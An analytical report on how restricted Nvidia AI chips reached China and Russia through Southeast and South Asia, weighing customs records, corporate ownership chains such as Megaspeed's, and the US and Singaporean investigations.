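Product codes are of limited help in identifying restricted chips because an A100 and a cheap office graphics card can share a code. The codes follow the Harmonized System, an international classification with one heading for computers, including servers, and another for computer parts. Vietnam's export rules account for this overlap by requiring a license only if the goods match both a listed code and a technical specification, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Analysts looking for restricted chips therefore depend mostly on the free-text description, which the trader or a shipping agent writes.

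### Identifying a chip and following it

In the clearest example, Bloomberg found that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Dell's website showed that this model contains high-performance chips from either Nvidia or AMD, so the model name alone could not identify the chips. But the data included more detailed specifications for 998 of the servers, which showed that they contained Nvidia H100s.

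Bloomberg then looked for the source of the servers. Shipping documents for at least 834 of them listed Malaysia as the country of origin, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Indian import data for March to August 2024 included 1,407 servers of the same model from Malaysia, more than the number that went to Russia. The model, origin and dates match, but without serial numbers nobody can be sure that a particular server imported from Malaysia was later shipped to Russia.

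Shreya did not respond to Bloomberg. Dell said it stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and runs a strict compliance program. Nvidia and AMD said they work with partners to ensure sales comply with export controls.

C4ADS used the same technique in its 2024 work with the *New York Times*. It found a Vietnamese company that "appeared to be" importing data-center servers from Taiwan labeled as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company also sent "similar server hardware" to a consignee in Beijing. This is a weaker match than Bloomberg's because C4ADS did not say that the servers sent to Beijing contained the chips. A company might import AI servers for customers in Vietnam and sell ordinary ones to China. C4ADS did not name the company in its announcement.

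AEOW/INPACT found six shipments, worth a combined $642,060, that were bound for two Chinese companies. In July and October 2024, Etron Vietnam Technologies sent batches of 8 and 16 A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong. AEOW/INPACT linked the exporter to a Chinese electronics group through a shared website, and cited a press article that described Elb as a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, which is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. If these links are right, a Chinese-owned company already had the chips when they reached Vietnam, and the 2023 headquarters rule applied from that point. AEOW/INPACT did not establish whether anyone held a US license for these transfers, and its article includes no reply from the companies.

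In the Malaysian example in "Covert Compute", a logistics company called United Despatch Agent exported two consignments to Chengdu Huo Feng Technology in southwestern China on Malaysia Airlines flights in February and March 2025. One was listed as "A100 GPU baseboard". AEOW/INPACT took this to mean a single A100 card, but Nvidia also makes baseboards that carry four or eight A100s, so the same description could cover up to eight times as many chips.

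The other entry was "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand and the H100 is a data-center chip. AEOW/INPACT suggested that someone may have been trying to disguise H100s as gaming cards. A clerical error seems at least as likely, since a smuggler trying to hide an H100 would probably not name it on the form.

The exporter named in the records for the same two consignments was a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, so the entries did not identify who owned the chips in Malaysia. AEOW/INPACT found that a company in Mumbai had supplied A100s to several Malaysian companies in 2024, but its article does not connect those chips to the ones flown to China the following year. AEOW/INPACT also could not find the Chengdu buyer. It suggested, on very weak evidence, that a Huawei computing center might benefit, mainly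 because the buyer's address was in the same high-tech zone.

### The 50 shipments

The 50 shipments in the C4ADS finding were worth $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each. That is almost exactly the price of one of the eight-GPU Dell servers that Bloomberg traced to Russia, which were worth about $300 million in all, or $270,000 each. The 50 shipments may therefore represent about 400 H100s. At the prices Chinese universities paid for individual chips in 2026, $13.4 million would buy roughly 370 H100s or 1,100 A100s. These figures are rough because exporters can understate the value on a declaration and a few large shipments could make up most of the total.

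Even the low end is several times the 56 chips in C4ADS's university finding. The trade is still small, with fifty shipments across three countries in three years, or fewer than 1.5 a month.

C4ADS writes that the shipments show "a consistent pattern of chip movement", but its summary does not define the pattern. The phrase could mean that the same exporters repeatedly supplied the same consignees, which would suggest an organized business, or only that chips kept moving in the same direction, which could happen with 50 unrelated traders. The summary does not break down the shipments by country, year or chip model, or name any of the companies. AEOW/INPACT's six shipments date from the same years and follow two of the same routes, so some or all of them may be among the 50 shipments.

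The heading for this finding refers to "Southeast Asian Trade Networks", although India is in South Asia. The label matters a little for policy because India's export controls and relations with Washington differ from those of Malaysia or Vietnam.

### Transshipment and diversion

A customs entry cannot show by itself that a shipment was diverted. If a Taiwanese manufacturer sells a server with eight H100s to a customer in Hong Kong who has a US license, and the server is transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur, that is lawful transshipment. It is diversion if the buyer told the manufacturer the server was for a Malaysian data center and then sent it to Hong Kong without a license. The Malaysian paperwork could look the same in both cases, with a local freight company as the exporter and a Hong Kong consignee. The cases differ in what the buyer told the seller and whether BIS issued a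 license, and a customs entry normally contains neither.

Lawful shipments of A100s and H100s were unlikely, because BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for both chips throughout the period. An accurate trade record of H100s bound for Hong Kong is therefore good evidence that somebody broke US law, but much weaker evidence of who did. The exporter may have deceived the seller, or the seller may have known where the chips were going.

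The evidence is weaker for RTX 4090s and for A800s shipped before the 2023 rule took effect. C4ADS describes all the GPUs as restricted, but without a model and a date for each shipment, readers cannot check whether the restriction applied at the time.

BIS is better placed to check, at least for Vietnam, where an official could compare an export entry with the US license under which the chip arrived. Most sales to Malaysia needed no license before November 2026, so only the seller's files would record where those chips were supposed to go.

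Trade records are also poor evidence of who finally used a chip, because the consignee may be a trading company that resells the goods within days. This is especially common in Hong Kong. *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing*, a Reuters story in The Standard, describes C4ADS customs data in which more than 200 Hong Kong companies shipped nearly $2 billion of goods to Russian buyers between August and December 2023. About $750 million of this was high-priority restricted items, including some Nvidia chips. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, from November 2026, identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from Hong Kong warehouses. At least one says it gets them from Malaysia. Some of the chips in C4ADS's 50 shipments may therefore have ended up in Russia.

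### Goods with false descriptions

C4ADS counted only chips that the trade data explicitly mentioned, so its method depends on exporters describing their goods truthfully. Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport show how much the count could miss.

On June 5, 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit, in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur airport. The servers were declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline gives the value in Singapore dollars. On October 15, officers found another 30 servers, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), declared as "electric components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that customs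 officials linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

Each of these consignments was worth nearly as much as all 50 shipments C4ADS identified put together. A search for "A100" or "H100" would have missed both. Officials said only that the servers were moving between two Asian countries and withheld other details because the cases were under investigation, so China is a plausible but unconfirmed destination. To assist each inquiry, customs called in a Malaysian company that had helped with the shipment.

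For most of the period, exporters in Malaysia and Vietnam had little reason to leave the names of restricted chips off customs forms, because the restrictions were American. Malaysia introduced its own controls on AI chips in July 2025, and Vietnam adopted a new licensing system that October. A truthful description can now lead to a seizure, so smugglers have more reason to lie, and searches of recent records will probably find a smaller share of the trade.

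Analysts can get around false export descriptions by comparing the totals that both countries record. Juniewicz did this for the research group Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler might declare "components" in Kuala Lumpur and servers on arrival, because buying the chips is legal in China and the importer there has less to hide.

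The $3.2 billion gap, for Malaysia alone, is more than 200 times the value of the shipments C4ADS identified. It is also less specific evidence, because totals do not identify a company or a chip, and some of the servers may have contained nothing restricted. National statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries usually record where they were heading. A server built in Malaysia and sold through a Hong Kong dealer could therefore appear as a Malaysian import in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Juniewicz's title uses the words "consistent with", and the comparison supports about that much.

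### What Malaysia, Vietnam and India have done

Malaysia has done the most of the three countries to control the chip trade. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. He said Washington wanted servers to reach the right data centers and not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). Zafrul formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules. The government also looked into reports that a Chinese company was using servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia for AI development, but found no evidence of illicit trade, The Straits Times reported.

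On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) began requiring a permit for all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) presents the requirement as a way to close regulatory gaps while the government considers adding the chips to its regular list of controlled goods. The requirement is based on the Strategic Trade Act's "catch-all" clause, which covers unlisted goods. Anyone who knows or has reason to suspect that such goods will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them.

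The directive may be narrower than the announcement. Baker McKenzie points out that exporters have to give notice only if they know or suspect that the chips will support weapons of mass destruction. A sale to a Chinese internet company that wants H100s to train a chatbot would not obviously meet that test. Customs officials seem to read the rule more broadly. When they announced the 2026 seizures, they said that re-exporting the servers required a permit, and the news reports mention no suspicion about weapons.

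Where the directive does apply, it closely follows American law. Its main chip category copies the corresponding US one, and an applicant for a Malaysian permit must submit a re-export license from the country of origin. A trader therefore needs permission from BIS to get a Malaysian permit.

In November 2026 the Malaysian government said it was working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Malaysia has a lot at stake. Bankers told the newspaper that about half of all financing deals for data centers planned there had stalled.

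Vietnam's main step is Decree 259, which took effect on October 10, 2025. It requires licenses to export, transship or re-export "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods that can also help make or operate weapons. The list includes high-performance integrated circuits, but according to Baker McKenzie, the ministries had yet to publish the exact codes and specifications that determine whether a given GPU is covered. An applicant must submit a letter committing the end user not to use the goods for weapons of mass destruction or supply them to designated entities. A company with a certified compliance program can get a 12-month license for unlimited quantities, so officials do not approve each of its shipments separately.

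Vietnam also drafted limits on goods that enter the country temporarily before re-export. The Nation's *Vietnam drafts new decree to tighten control on temporary imports and re-exports* (2025) reports that such goods could stay for 60 days, with two possible 30-day extensions, and would have to pass through the main border checkpoints. Previously, there was no time limit. The draft was meant to curb smuggling and trade disputes in general and was not a response to AI chips in particular.

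Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, a 2026 commentary by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, credits Malaysia with the quickest response in Southeast Asia. Mako argues that a lack of expertise holds back many governments in the region more than a lack of political will. The airport seizures required only an inspection of the cargo, but to enforce new rules, regulators would have to trace chains of holding companies and monitor rapidly growing data centers. Several do not have the staff or resources to do this.

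India has an older export-control system, built around a list of sensitive goods called SCOMET. Bhandari, a fellow at the research center Carnegie India, writes that India belongs to three of the four main international export-control groups and that its system only partly follows American standards. It probably differs from them on AI chips. According to extracts from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Bloomberg found that Shreya's exports to Russia, including H100 servers, were legal in India, even though the United States and the European Union restricted the same goods. An Indian trader who sends H100s to Hong Kong may likewise violate US law without breaking Indian law.

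India's record on Russia suggests that American pressure has had less effect in India than in Malaysia. In 2024, US and European officials told Bloomberg that India had become the second-largest supplier of restricted technology to Russia, after China, with $95 million of exports in July alone. Some complained that Indian officials responded little when they raised the matter, according to Fortune (2024). The American license requirement of November 2026 covers Malaysia and four other countries, but not India.

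## Company records and the ownership of Megaspeed

Customs data can show which company imported a chip, but an analyst needs company records to find out who owns that company. Under the 2023 headquarters rule, whether a sale needed a US license can depend on that ownership. C4ADS used company records to study Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business.

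### How analysts trace an owner

Most countries keep a register of companies, which usually lists each company's address and directors and, in places such as Singapore, its shareholders. If a shareholder is itself a company, an analyst looks that company up too, and continues until the chain reaches a person or a government, or the records run out. Listed companies also have to disclose their large shareholders and main subsidiaries. Sayari, a business that sells corporate data, used Chinese records in this way to trace a Texas manufacturer to a Tianjin government commission that manages state-owned assets.

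A made-up chain shows how ownership and control can differ:

| Company | Shareholders |
|---|---|
| Chip importer in Malaysia | Singapore company, 100% |
| Singapore company | British Virgin Islands company, 60%; Singaporean investor, 40% |
| British Virgin Islands company | Shenzhen manufacturer, 51%; investment fund, 49% |

The Shenzhen manufacturer owns 51% of the offshore company, which owns 60% of the importer, so its share of the importer's profits is 30.6%, less than the Singaporean investor's 40%. But the manufacturer has a majority of the votes in the offshore company, which has a majority in the importer, so the manufacturer can choose the importer's directors. That makes it the ultimate parent, and the importer would need a license for restricted chips. The British Virgin Islands does not publish lists of shareholders, so an outsider would probably see only the Singaporean investor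 and the offshore company's name.

Company records can also name a nominee, who holds shares or a director's seat on behalf of another person, usually under a private agreement. Nominees are legal and common. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, and local firms supply such directors to foreign clients for a fee. A nominee shareholder looks like any other in a public register, and the person giving the instructions may not appear there.

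Someone can control a company without owning shares in it. WireScreen's *Shell Games and Power Maps* mentions relatives who quietly exert influence and variable interest entities, a structure common in China in which contracts give one company control of another. A lender or customer that provides most of a company's money can also influence how it is run. Sayari adds that standard ownership checks often miss the influence of Communist Party members in senior posts at Chinese companies. The problem is real, though both firms have a commercial reason to stress it because they sell tools for finding such links.

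When shareholder records don't show who owns a company, analysts turn to circumstantial links such as a shared address, a former employer or a similar logo. These are useful leads, but it is easy to read too much into them. For example, hundreds of unrelated companies may list the same accounting firm's address as their own.

### From 7Road to Megaspeed

Megaspeed was once the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company. In 2023, 7Road split off its Singapore operation and renamed it Megaspeed, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025).

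Bloomberg later published a more detailed chain of ownership, which Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) recounts. Around March 2023, five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road Holdings sold the Singapore subsidiary to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. She also goes by Alice Huang and is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In November 2023, her company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company that belongs to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean whom The New York Times calls James Tan. Four days after the sale, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

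The sale to Tan came the month after BIS announced the headquarters rule, so Megaspeed acquired a Singaporean owner just as ownership began to determine which companies could buy restricted chips abroad. The timing may be a coincidence. It is also legal to move a business out of Chinese ownership so that it can buy American technology, provided that the change in ownership is real.

Huang's role after the sale makes this harder to judge. The New York Times found that Megaspeed's corporate paperwork listed her as managing director for its first eight months, which would have ended around the time of the sale. Yet she was still attending industry events as a Megaspeed executive in June 2024, and she left the company only in 2025. This is consistent with a sale that existed only on paper, but also with a real one, since founders often stay on after selling a business. She did not respond to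 the newspaper's requests for comment.

Reporters also had trouble finding Tan. His shell company's address led them to an accounting firm in Singapore, where employees said they did not know how to reach him. A human resources manager at Megaspeed said Tan was never in the office. This does not prove that he holds the shares for somebody else, and neither newspaper reported that he does.

It is also unclear how Megaspeed paid for its chips. According to Bloomberg, it had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. The New York Times found that it bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in roughly three months from mid-2024. Lenders may have financed the purchases, or customers may have paid in advance for computing time. If those customers were Chinese, they could have had considerable influence over Megaspeed without owning any shares.

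### Speedmatrix, its suppliers and its customers

Megaspeed made its Malaysian purchases through Speedmatrix, a subsidiary it set up in early 2024. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion, according to trade records that The New York Times obtained from ImportGenius.

One entry, dated June 27, 2024, records $25.4 million worth of servers flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The description includes "H800", the slowed-down chip for China that BIS had restricted in October 2023. Some of what Speedmatrix bought may therefore have been stock that Nvidia's partners could no longer easily sell in China.

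The address on the shipping records was a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. Speedmatrix also had an office in a shopping mall in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where an administrator told a reporter that it was "not clear" what the company did. A business that rents out chips needs few staff, and its equipment normally sits in other companies' data centers, so these premises are less odd than they look.

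Aivres Systems of San Jose, California, sent the H800 servers and supplied most of the advanced chips in the Malaysian records. WireScreen identifies Aivres as the US subsidiary of Inspur, the blacklisted Chinese server maker. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres can buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company. A sale between two companies in the United States is not an export, so a license could be required only when the servers leave the country. Inspur and Aivres did not respond to the newspaper.

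Accounts differ on how much of Aivres belongs to Inspur. Asia Times calls it a subsidiary, while Tom's Hardware reports that some say Inspur owns only part of it. The size of Inspur's stake matters because a minority shareholder usually cannot direct a company's sales by itself.

Megaspeed placed its chips in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, including sites at Sedenak Tech Park and Nusajaya Tech Park in Johor. When American officials inspected Megaspeed's equipment at Sedenak in September 2024, some of it was still in boxes. Tom's Hardware reported that Bridge Data Centers, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, later removed Megaspeed as a tenant.

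Bloomberg named the Chinese internet company Alibaba as a key customer, and the human resources manager said most of Megaspeed's clients were Chinese. Renting to Chinese clients was generally lawful at the time, but according to The New York Times, an operator could still break the law if it was acting on behalf of a Chinese company. Megaspeed could therefore lawfully buy chips and then find Chinese customers, but it might not be able to buy them as a Chinese company's agent. Contracts and bank records, unlike a share register, would help to distinguish these cases.

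### Differing accounts of the owners

C4ADS writes that Megaspeed has "a web of ultimate beneficial owners" with possible ties to China. Its executive summary does not name those owners, give their shares or explain what counts as a tie. Bloomberg's ownership chain, by contrast, ends with one person, Tan. C4ADS may have found other people behind his company, or it may be including former owners. It counts Megaspeed's ownership among its three pathways to China, but a finding of possible ties does not support so strong a claim.

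The finding is also not fully independent of the newspaper reports, because The New York Times used analysis by C4ADS, along with corporate and trade records from WireScreen and Sayari, for its 2025 article. The newspaper found that Huang and 7Road had close ties to a network of wealthy investors and technology companies with data center projects in China. Before joining Megaspeed, Huang was executive director of a Shanghai-based fund that had invested in 7Road.

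According to the newspaper, 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments, but it does not give the size of their stakes. Four days after the article appeared, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas wrote to the US commerce secretary to request an investigation of Megaspeed's ownership. The letter, published by his office (2025), calls 7Road "Chinese government-owned". This is a stronger description than the newspaper's, but the letter cites the article as its source on Megaspeed, so it is not separate evidence. The letter also calls Huang a former state media reporter, a detail the newspaper found in an online biography but could not confirm.

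*The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, a TIME investigation (Ganguly, 2026), describes the connection as one to "historical Chinese state investment". This wording is more careful because the state investors held shares in 7Road, Megaspeed's former parent, and a stake in a former parent does not by itself give control of Megaspeed today.

The accounts of Huang's position are easier to reconcile. The New York Times describes her as an executive and mentions no shares, while Bloomberg found that she controlled the company that owned Megaspeed for part of 2023. Both can be true, because the Times was describing her job and Megaspeed's current owner, not its earlier owners. If Bloomberg is right, Megaspeed passed from a Chinese company to its founder's offshore company and then to its present owner within a year.

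Nvidia said its compliance team had determined that Megaspeed was "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China", with no Chinese shareholders. The ownership claim fits the chain Bloomberg described, provided Tan holds the shares for himself. The claim about operation is harder to reconcile with the human resources manager's statement to The New York Times that most of the directors were based in China and seldom visited Singapore. When a reporter visited the Singapore office on a weekday, only two employees were there. If BIS considered where Megaspeed's managers worked, it might question whether the company was headquartered outside China, even with a Singaporean owner. Megaspeed told the newspaper that it was "a Singapore-based company" and complied fully with US export controls.

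### The imports and the missing chips

The $4.6 billion in imports that C4ADS cites for Megaspeed comes from Bloomberg, which calculated it from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. C4ADS dates the imports to 2022 through 2025, but Bloomberg's count starts with Megaspeed's founding in 2023 and runs through November 2025. It covers around 136,000 Nvidia chips, at an average of about $34,000 each. More than half were Blackwell chips.

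The largest of the other figures reported for Megaspeed comes from International Business Times' *Reuters* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story about Nvidia hardware contracts that Megaspeed recorded. A contract may cover goods that never arrived, so this figure does not contradict the lower import totals.

| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Restricted technology shipped to Speedmatrix, June 2024 to June 2025 | The New York Times |
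| $4.6 billion | Nvidia chips imported from 2023 to November 2025 | Bloomberg, retold by Thairath Online |
| $13.3 billion | Nvidia hardware contracts | Reuters, retold by International Business Times |

These sums measure the value of the chips Megaspeed ordered or brought into Southeast Asia, not the value of chips that reached China. Megaspeed could lawfully use the chips in Southeast Asia if its ownership was as it stated.

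Bloomberg's more serious finding was that the number of chips Megaspeed had imported did not match the data centers that were supposed to hold them. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, and a rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 120. At those rates, 136,000 chips would need roughly 170 to 230 megawatts before cooling, which is the output of a small power station. Buildings with that much capacity are hard to overlook, so such a mismatch is hard to hide. Bloomberg still reported no clear evidence that Megaspeed had illegally sent chips to China.

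At least part of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Chips can sit in warehouses while a data center is under construction, and Megaspeed may have rented space that Bloomberg did not know about. A chip can also appear twice in customs data if a company imports it into Malaysia and then moves it to Indonesia, unless the analyst removes the second entry.

Nvidia responded mainly by citing its own checks. In October 2025 it told The New York Times that employees had visited Megaspeed's facilities several times, most recently that week, and had found a "small commercial cloud" and "no evidence of diversion". *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the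 missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held.

Bloomberg's reporting from November 2026, which Stanciuc summarizes, weakens this reply. Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, and Bloomberg found it was 50,000 too low. That is more than a third of the 136,000. If Nvidia used the same count for its inspections, its employees could have found every chip on their list and still missed tens of thousands. Nvidia had also told US officials it had visited eight data center operators. Two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment. The two might have known the equipment under another company's name, such as Speedmatrix, but the discrepancy makes the visits less reassuring.

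It is also unclear when Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed. Nvidia now says it banned all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025, and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components. Yet Stanciuc reports that Malaysian trade data for November 2025 include more than 17,500 GB300 chips for Megaspeed, worth about $787 million. That seems too large a shipment to be spare parts. The chips may have come from a server maker that bought them before the ban.

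Nvidia's earlier statements are also hard to reconcile with a June ban. In October 2025 it confirmed to The New York Times that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but did not explain why. In November it told Bloomberg that it had raised the question with American officials, who replied that it did not have to stop supplying Megaspeed.

After Bloomberg's first investigation in December 2025, Megaspeed denied any part in illegal deliveries and called the article potentially misleading. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census that matched serial numbers to import records could settle much of the dispute, especially if Megaspeed let outsiders check it.

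### Does Chinese ownership imply diversion?

If a document showed that a company in Shenzhen secretly owned Megaspeed, BIS would have good grounds to argue that Megaspeed had needed licenses for its restricted data-center chips, even if every chip was still in Johor. The document would be much weaker evidence that chips had been diverted to China, because a Chinese-owned company can keep its chips in Malaysia and let customers in China use them over the network.

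Diversion doesn't require a Chinese owner. The pharmaceutical company that exported servers with H100s to Russia was Indian, and a trader of any nationality can profit from sending chips to a country where they are scarce.

Chinese ownership makes diversion more likely in some circumstances. A parent company with its own data centers in China can use the chips there, and it can order a subsidiary to send them without finding a buyer or agreeing on a price. But a parent that can already use the chips remotely has less reason to risk smuggling them. Whether ownership raises the risk depends on what the parent wants the chips for. It might want them inside China to train on sensitive data, for example.

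The gap in the chip count and the evidence from China are therefore more relevant to diversion than anything in the ownership records. Crypto News Navigator, retelling Bloomberg's reporting, describes a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding, claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia and advertised jobs near a Shanghai site for work on restricted Nvidia GPUs. TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* reports that filings place restricted Blackwell servers in a data center tied to Megaspeed's founder.

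If the filings are accurate, restricted chips reached a Chinese site with a connection to Huang. But they may not have come through Megaspeed, since a founder can have several businesses with different suppliers. Shilov (2026) reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the US government put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List in November 2026 over concerns about diversion.

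### Two Chinese-owned customers in California

Ownership is much clearer for two Nvidia customers in the United States. On November 25, 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that both had Chinese owners, which gave China "potential access" to the technology. C4ADS did the analysis at CBS's request, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*. The CBS report therefore applies C4ADS's method a second time and does not test it independently.

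One of the customers is RiCloud AI, a data center company in San Jose. According to Faisal (2026) in *CBS Investigation*, Nvidia accepted the company as a partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later promoted it to preferred partner. Nvidia reports sales to RiCloud AI as domestic in its filings. CBS found that RiCloud AI's parent is Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, which is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

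Yuxing shows why analysts separate where a company is registered from where it is run. It is incorporated in Bermuda, according to the first page of Yuxing InfoTech's *Profit Warning*. An ownership search that stopped at the country of registration would classify RiCloud AI as Bermudian, while the headquarters rule would treat its parent, Yuxing, as Chinese.

Similar names can also mislead a researcher. In 2022, Yuxing InfoTech announced that RiCloud Corp., an indirect wholly-owned subsidiary, had received permission to occupy a new data center in the United States. The filing is evidence that Yuxing openly ran an American business under the RiCloud name, but it doesn't establish who owns RiCloud AI Inc., a separate company formed in 2025. The link between Yuxing and the newer company therefore rests on CBS's own records.

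The evidence of military ties is weaker. CBS reported that Yuxing's chief executive and co-owner, Cong Yu, has a degree in national defense mobilization from a college run by the Chinese military. The degree does not show that the military has any influence over the company. *How Some Chinese Companies Obscure Ties to China* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, offers a stricter test. It uses the term "false flag company" for a firm that presents itself as American but belongs to a Chinese company that is state-owned or has significant military ties. It is doubtful that RiCloud AI meets that definition on the evidence CBS gives.

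In 2026 RiCloud AI agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known for importing whisky, for $120 million. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 2,400 chips. Deutscher notes that Agencia's profit the year before was $609,000, about half of one percent of the price. Like Megaspeed, Agencia was a small company that had taken on an enormous order, so it would be useful to know who was paying and who would use the servers. Agencia may simply have raised money to enter a booming business.

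US authorities had not accused RiCloud AI or Yuxing of any violation, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026). Faisal writes that the CBS report did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. Neither Faisal nor Deutscher includes a reply from RiCloud AI or Yuxing.

The other customer is Aivres, Megaspeed's main supplier in the Malaysian records. It is an "elite" partner, the highest level in Nvidia's program. Kommersant reports that Aivres used to be called Inspur, like its parent, and changed its name after the United States blacklisted the parent in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the Entity List. It fits ITIF's definition better than RiCloud AI does, because the US government listed Inspur specifically for supporting the Chinese military.

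CBS also cites a New York Times analysis of trade records, which found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Computers with Blackwell chips made up about $3 billion of that. Kommersant names Megaspeed and another company in Malaysia, Aolani, as the recipients, and Asia Times reports that Chinese customers including Alibaba and ByteDance ultimately used the servers. Some of these exports are the same goods that Bloomberg counted as Megaspeed's imports, so the two totals can't be added together.

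## US and Singaporean investigations of Megaspeed

C4ADS could use only records it could search or buy. Government investigators can demand a seller's files, inspect equipment and question managers, and the United States and Singapore have both used such powers on Megaspeed. Neither government has published its evidence. Most public information about the two inquiries comes from short official statements in November 2026 and the rule that added Megaspeed to the Entity List.

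### The American inquiry

Megaspeed became widely known in November 2026 through reports of a personal relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. On November 16 the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) issued a joint statement about their investigation of the company. They wrote that they do not usually comment on open cases but wanted to correct inaccurate reports.

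The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024, after its monitoring of chip sales turned up suspicious activity. American officials had inspected Megaspeed's equipment at Sedenak by that September. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. They needed the indirect sales records because Megaspeed bought much of its hardware from server makers such as Aivres, and Nvidia's own invoices would not have shown those purchases.

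In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an end-use check at the company with Singaporean law enforcement officers. The BIS agents also interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments describe as Megaspeed's CEO at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments did not report what the agents found. They wrote that the check took place "at Megaspeed", which could mean an office or a data center. Singaporean officers were there, which suggests that the agents visited the Singapore office, but the chips were supposed to be in Malaysia and Indonesia. At an office, the agents could have read contracts and questioned Huang, but they could not have counted the chips.

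The Justice Department's involvement suggests that officials suspected more than careless paperwork, because in a criminal case prosecutors must prove that somebody broke the export rules willfully. BIS can fine a company without proving that. The departments promised to act on any criminal conduct "that may have occurred", which leaves open whether any did.

The departments' statement supports Nvidia's account of when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. It also makes Nvidia's comments to The New York Times that October look incomplete, because Nvidia did not explain then why Megaspeed's orders had stopped. Nvidia's assurance that it had found no diversion could still be true, since a company may stop selling to a customer as a precaution. Nvidia made its decision the month after investigators asked for its records, so it may have been reacting to the inquiry, though the departments do not claim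 to have requested the ban.

Nvidia's "no sell" list is a private measure. Nvidia can refuse to supply a customer and press its partners to do the same, but an independent reseller that already has chips has no legal duty to follow the list. This may explain why Megaspeed still appeared as a recipient of new chips in Malaysian trade data for November 2025.

The Commerce Department had its own reasons to publish the chronology. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the failure to blacklist Megaspeed. Bessent said that many departments had pushed for a listing but "Commerce had the pen". The joint statement praises Lutnick by name and credits the Commerce Department with starting the case. The dates are probably reliable, because Nvidia and Megaspeed could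 easily contradict false ones, but the departments chose which events to include.

### Singapore's inquiry

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, and their senior officers in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes the suspected offenses as false declarations about server purchases, and related crimes. The ministry added that no foreign government had asked for the investigation.

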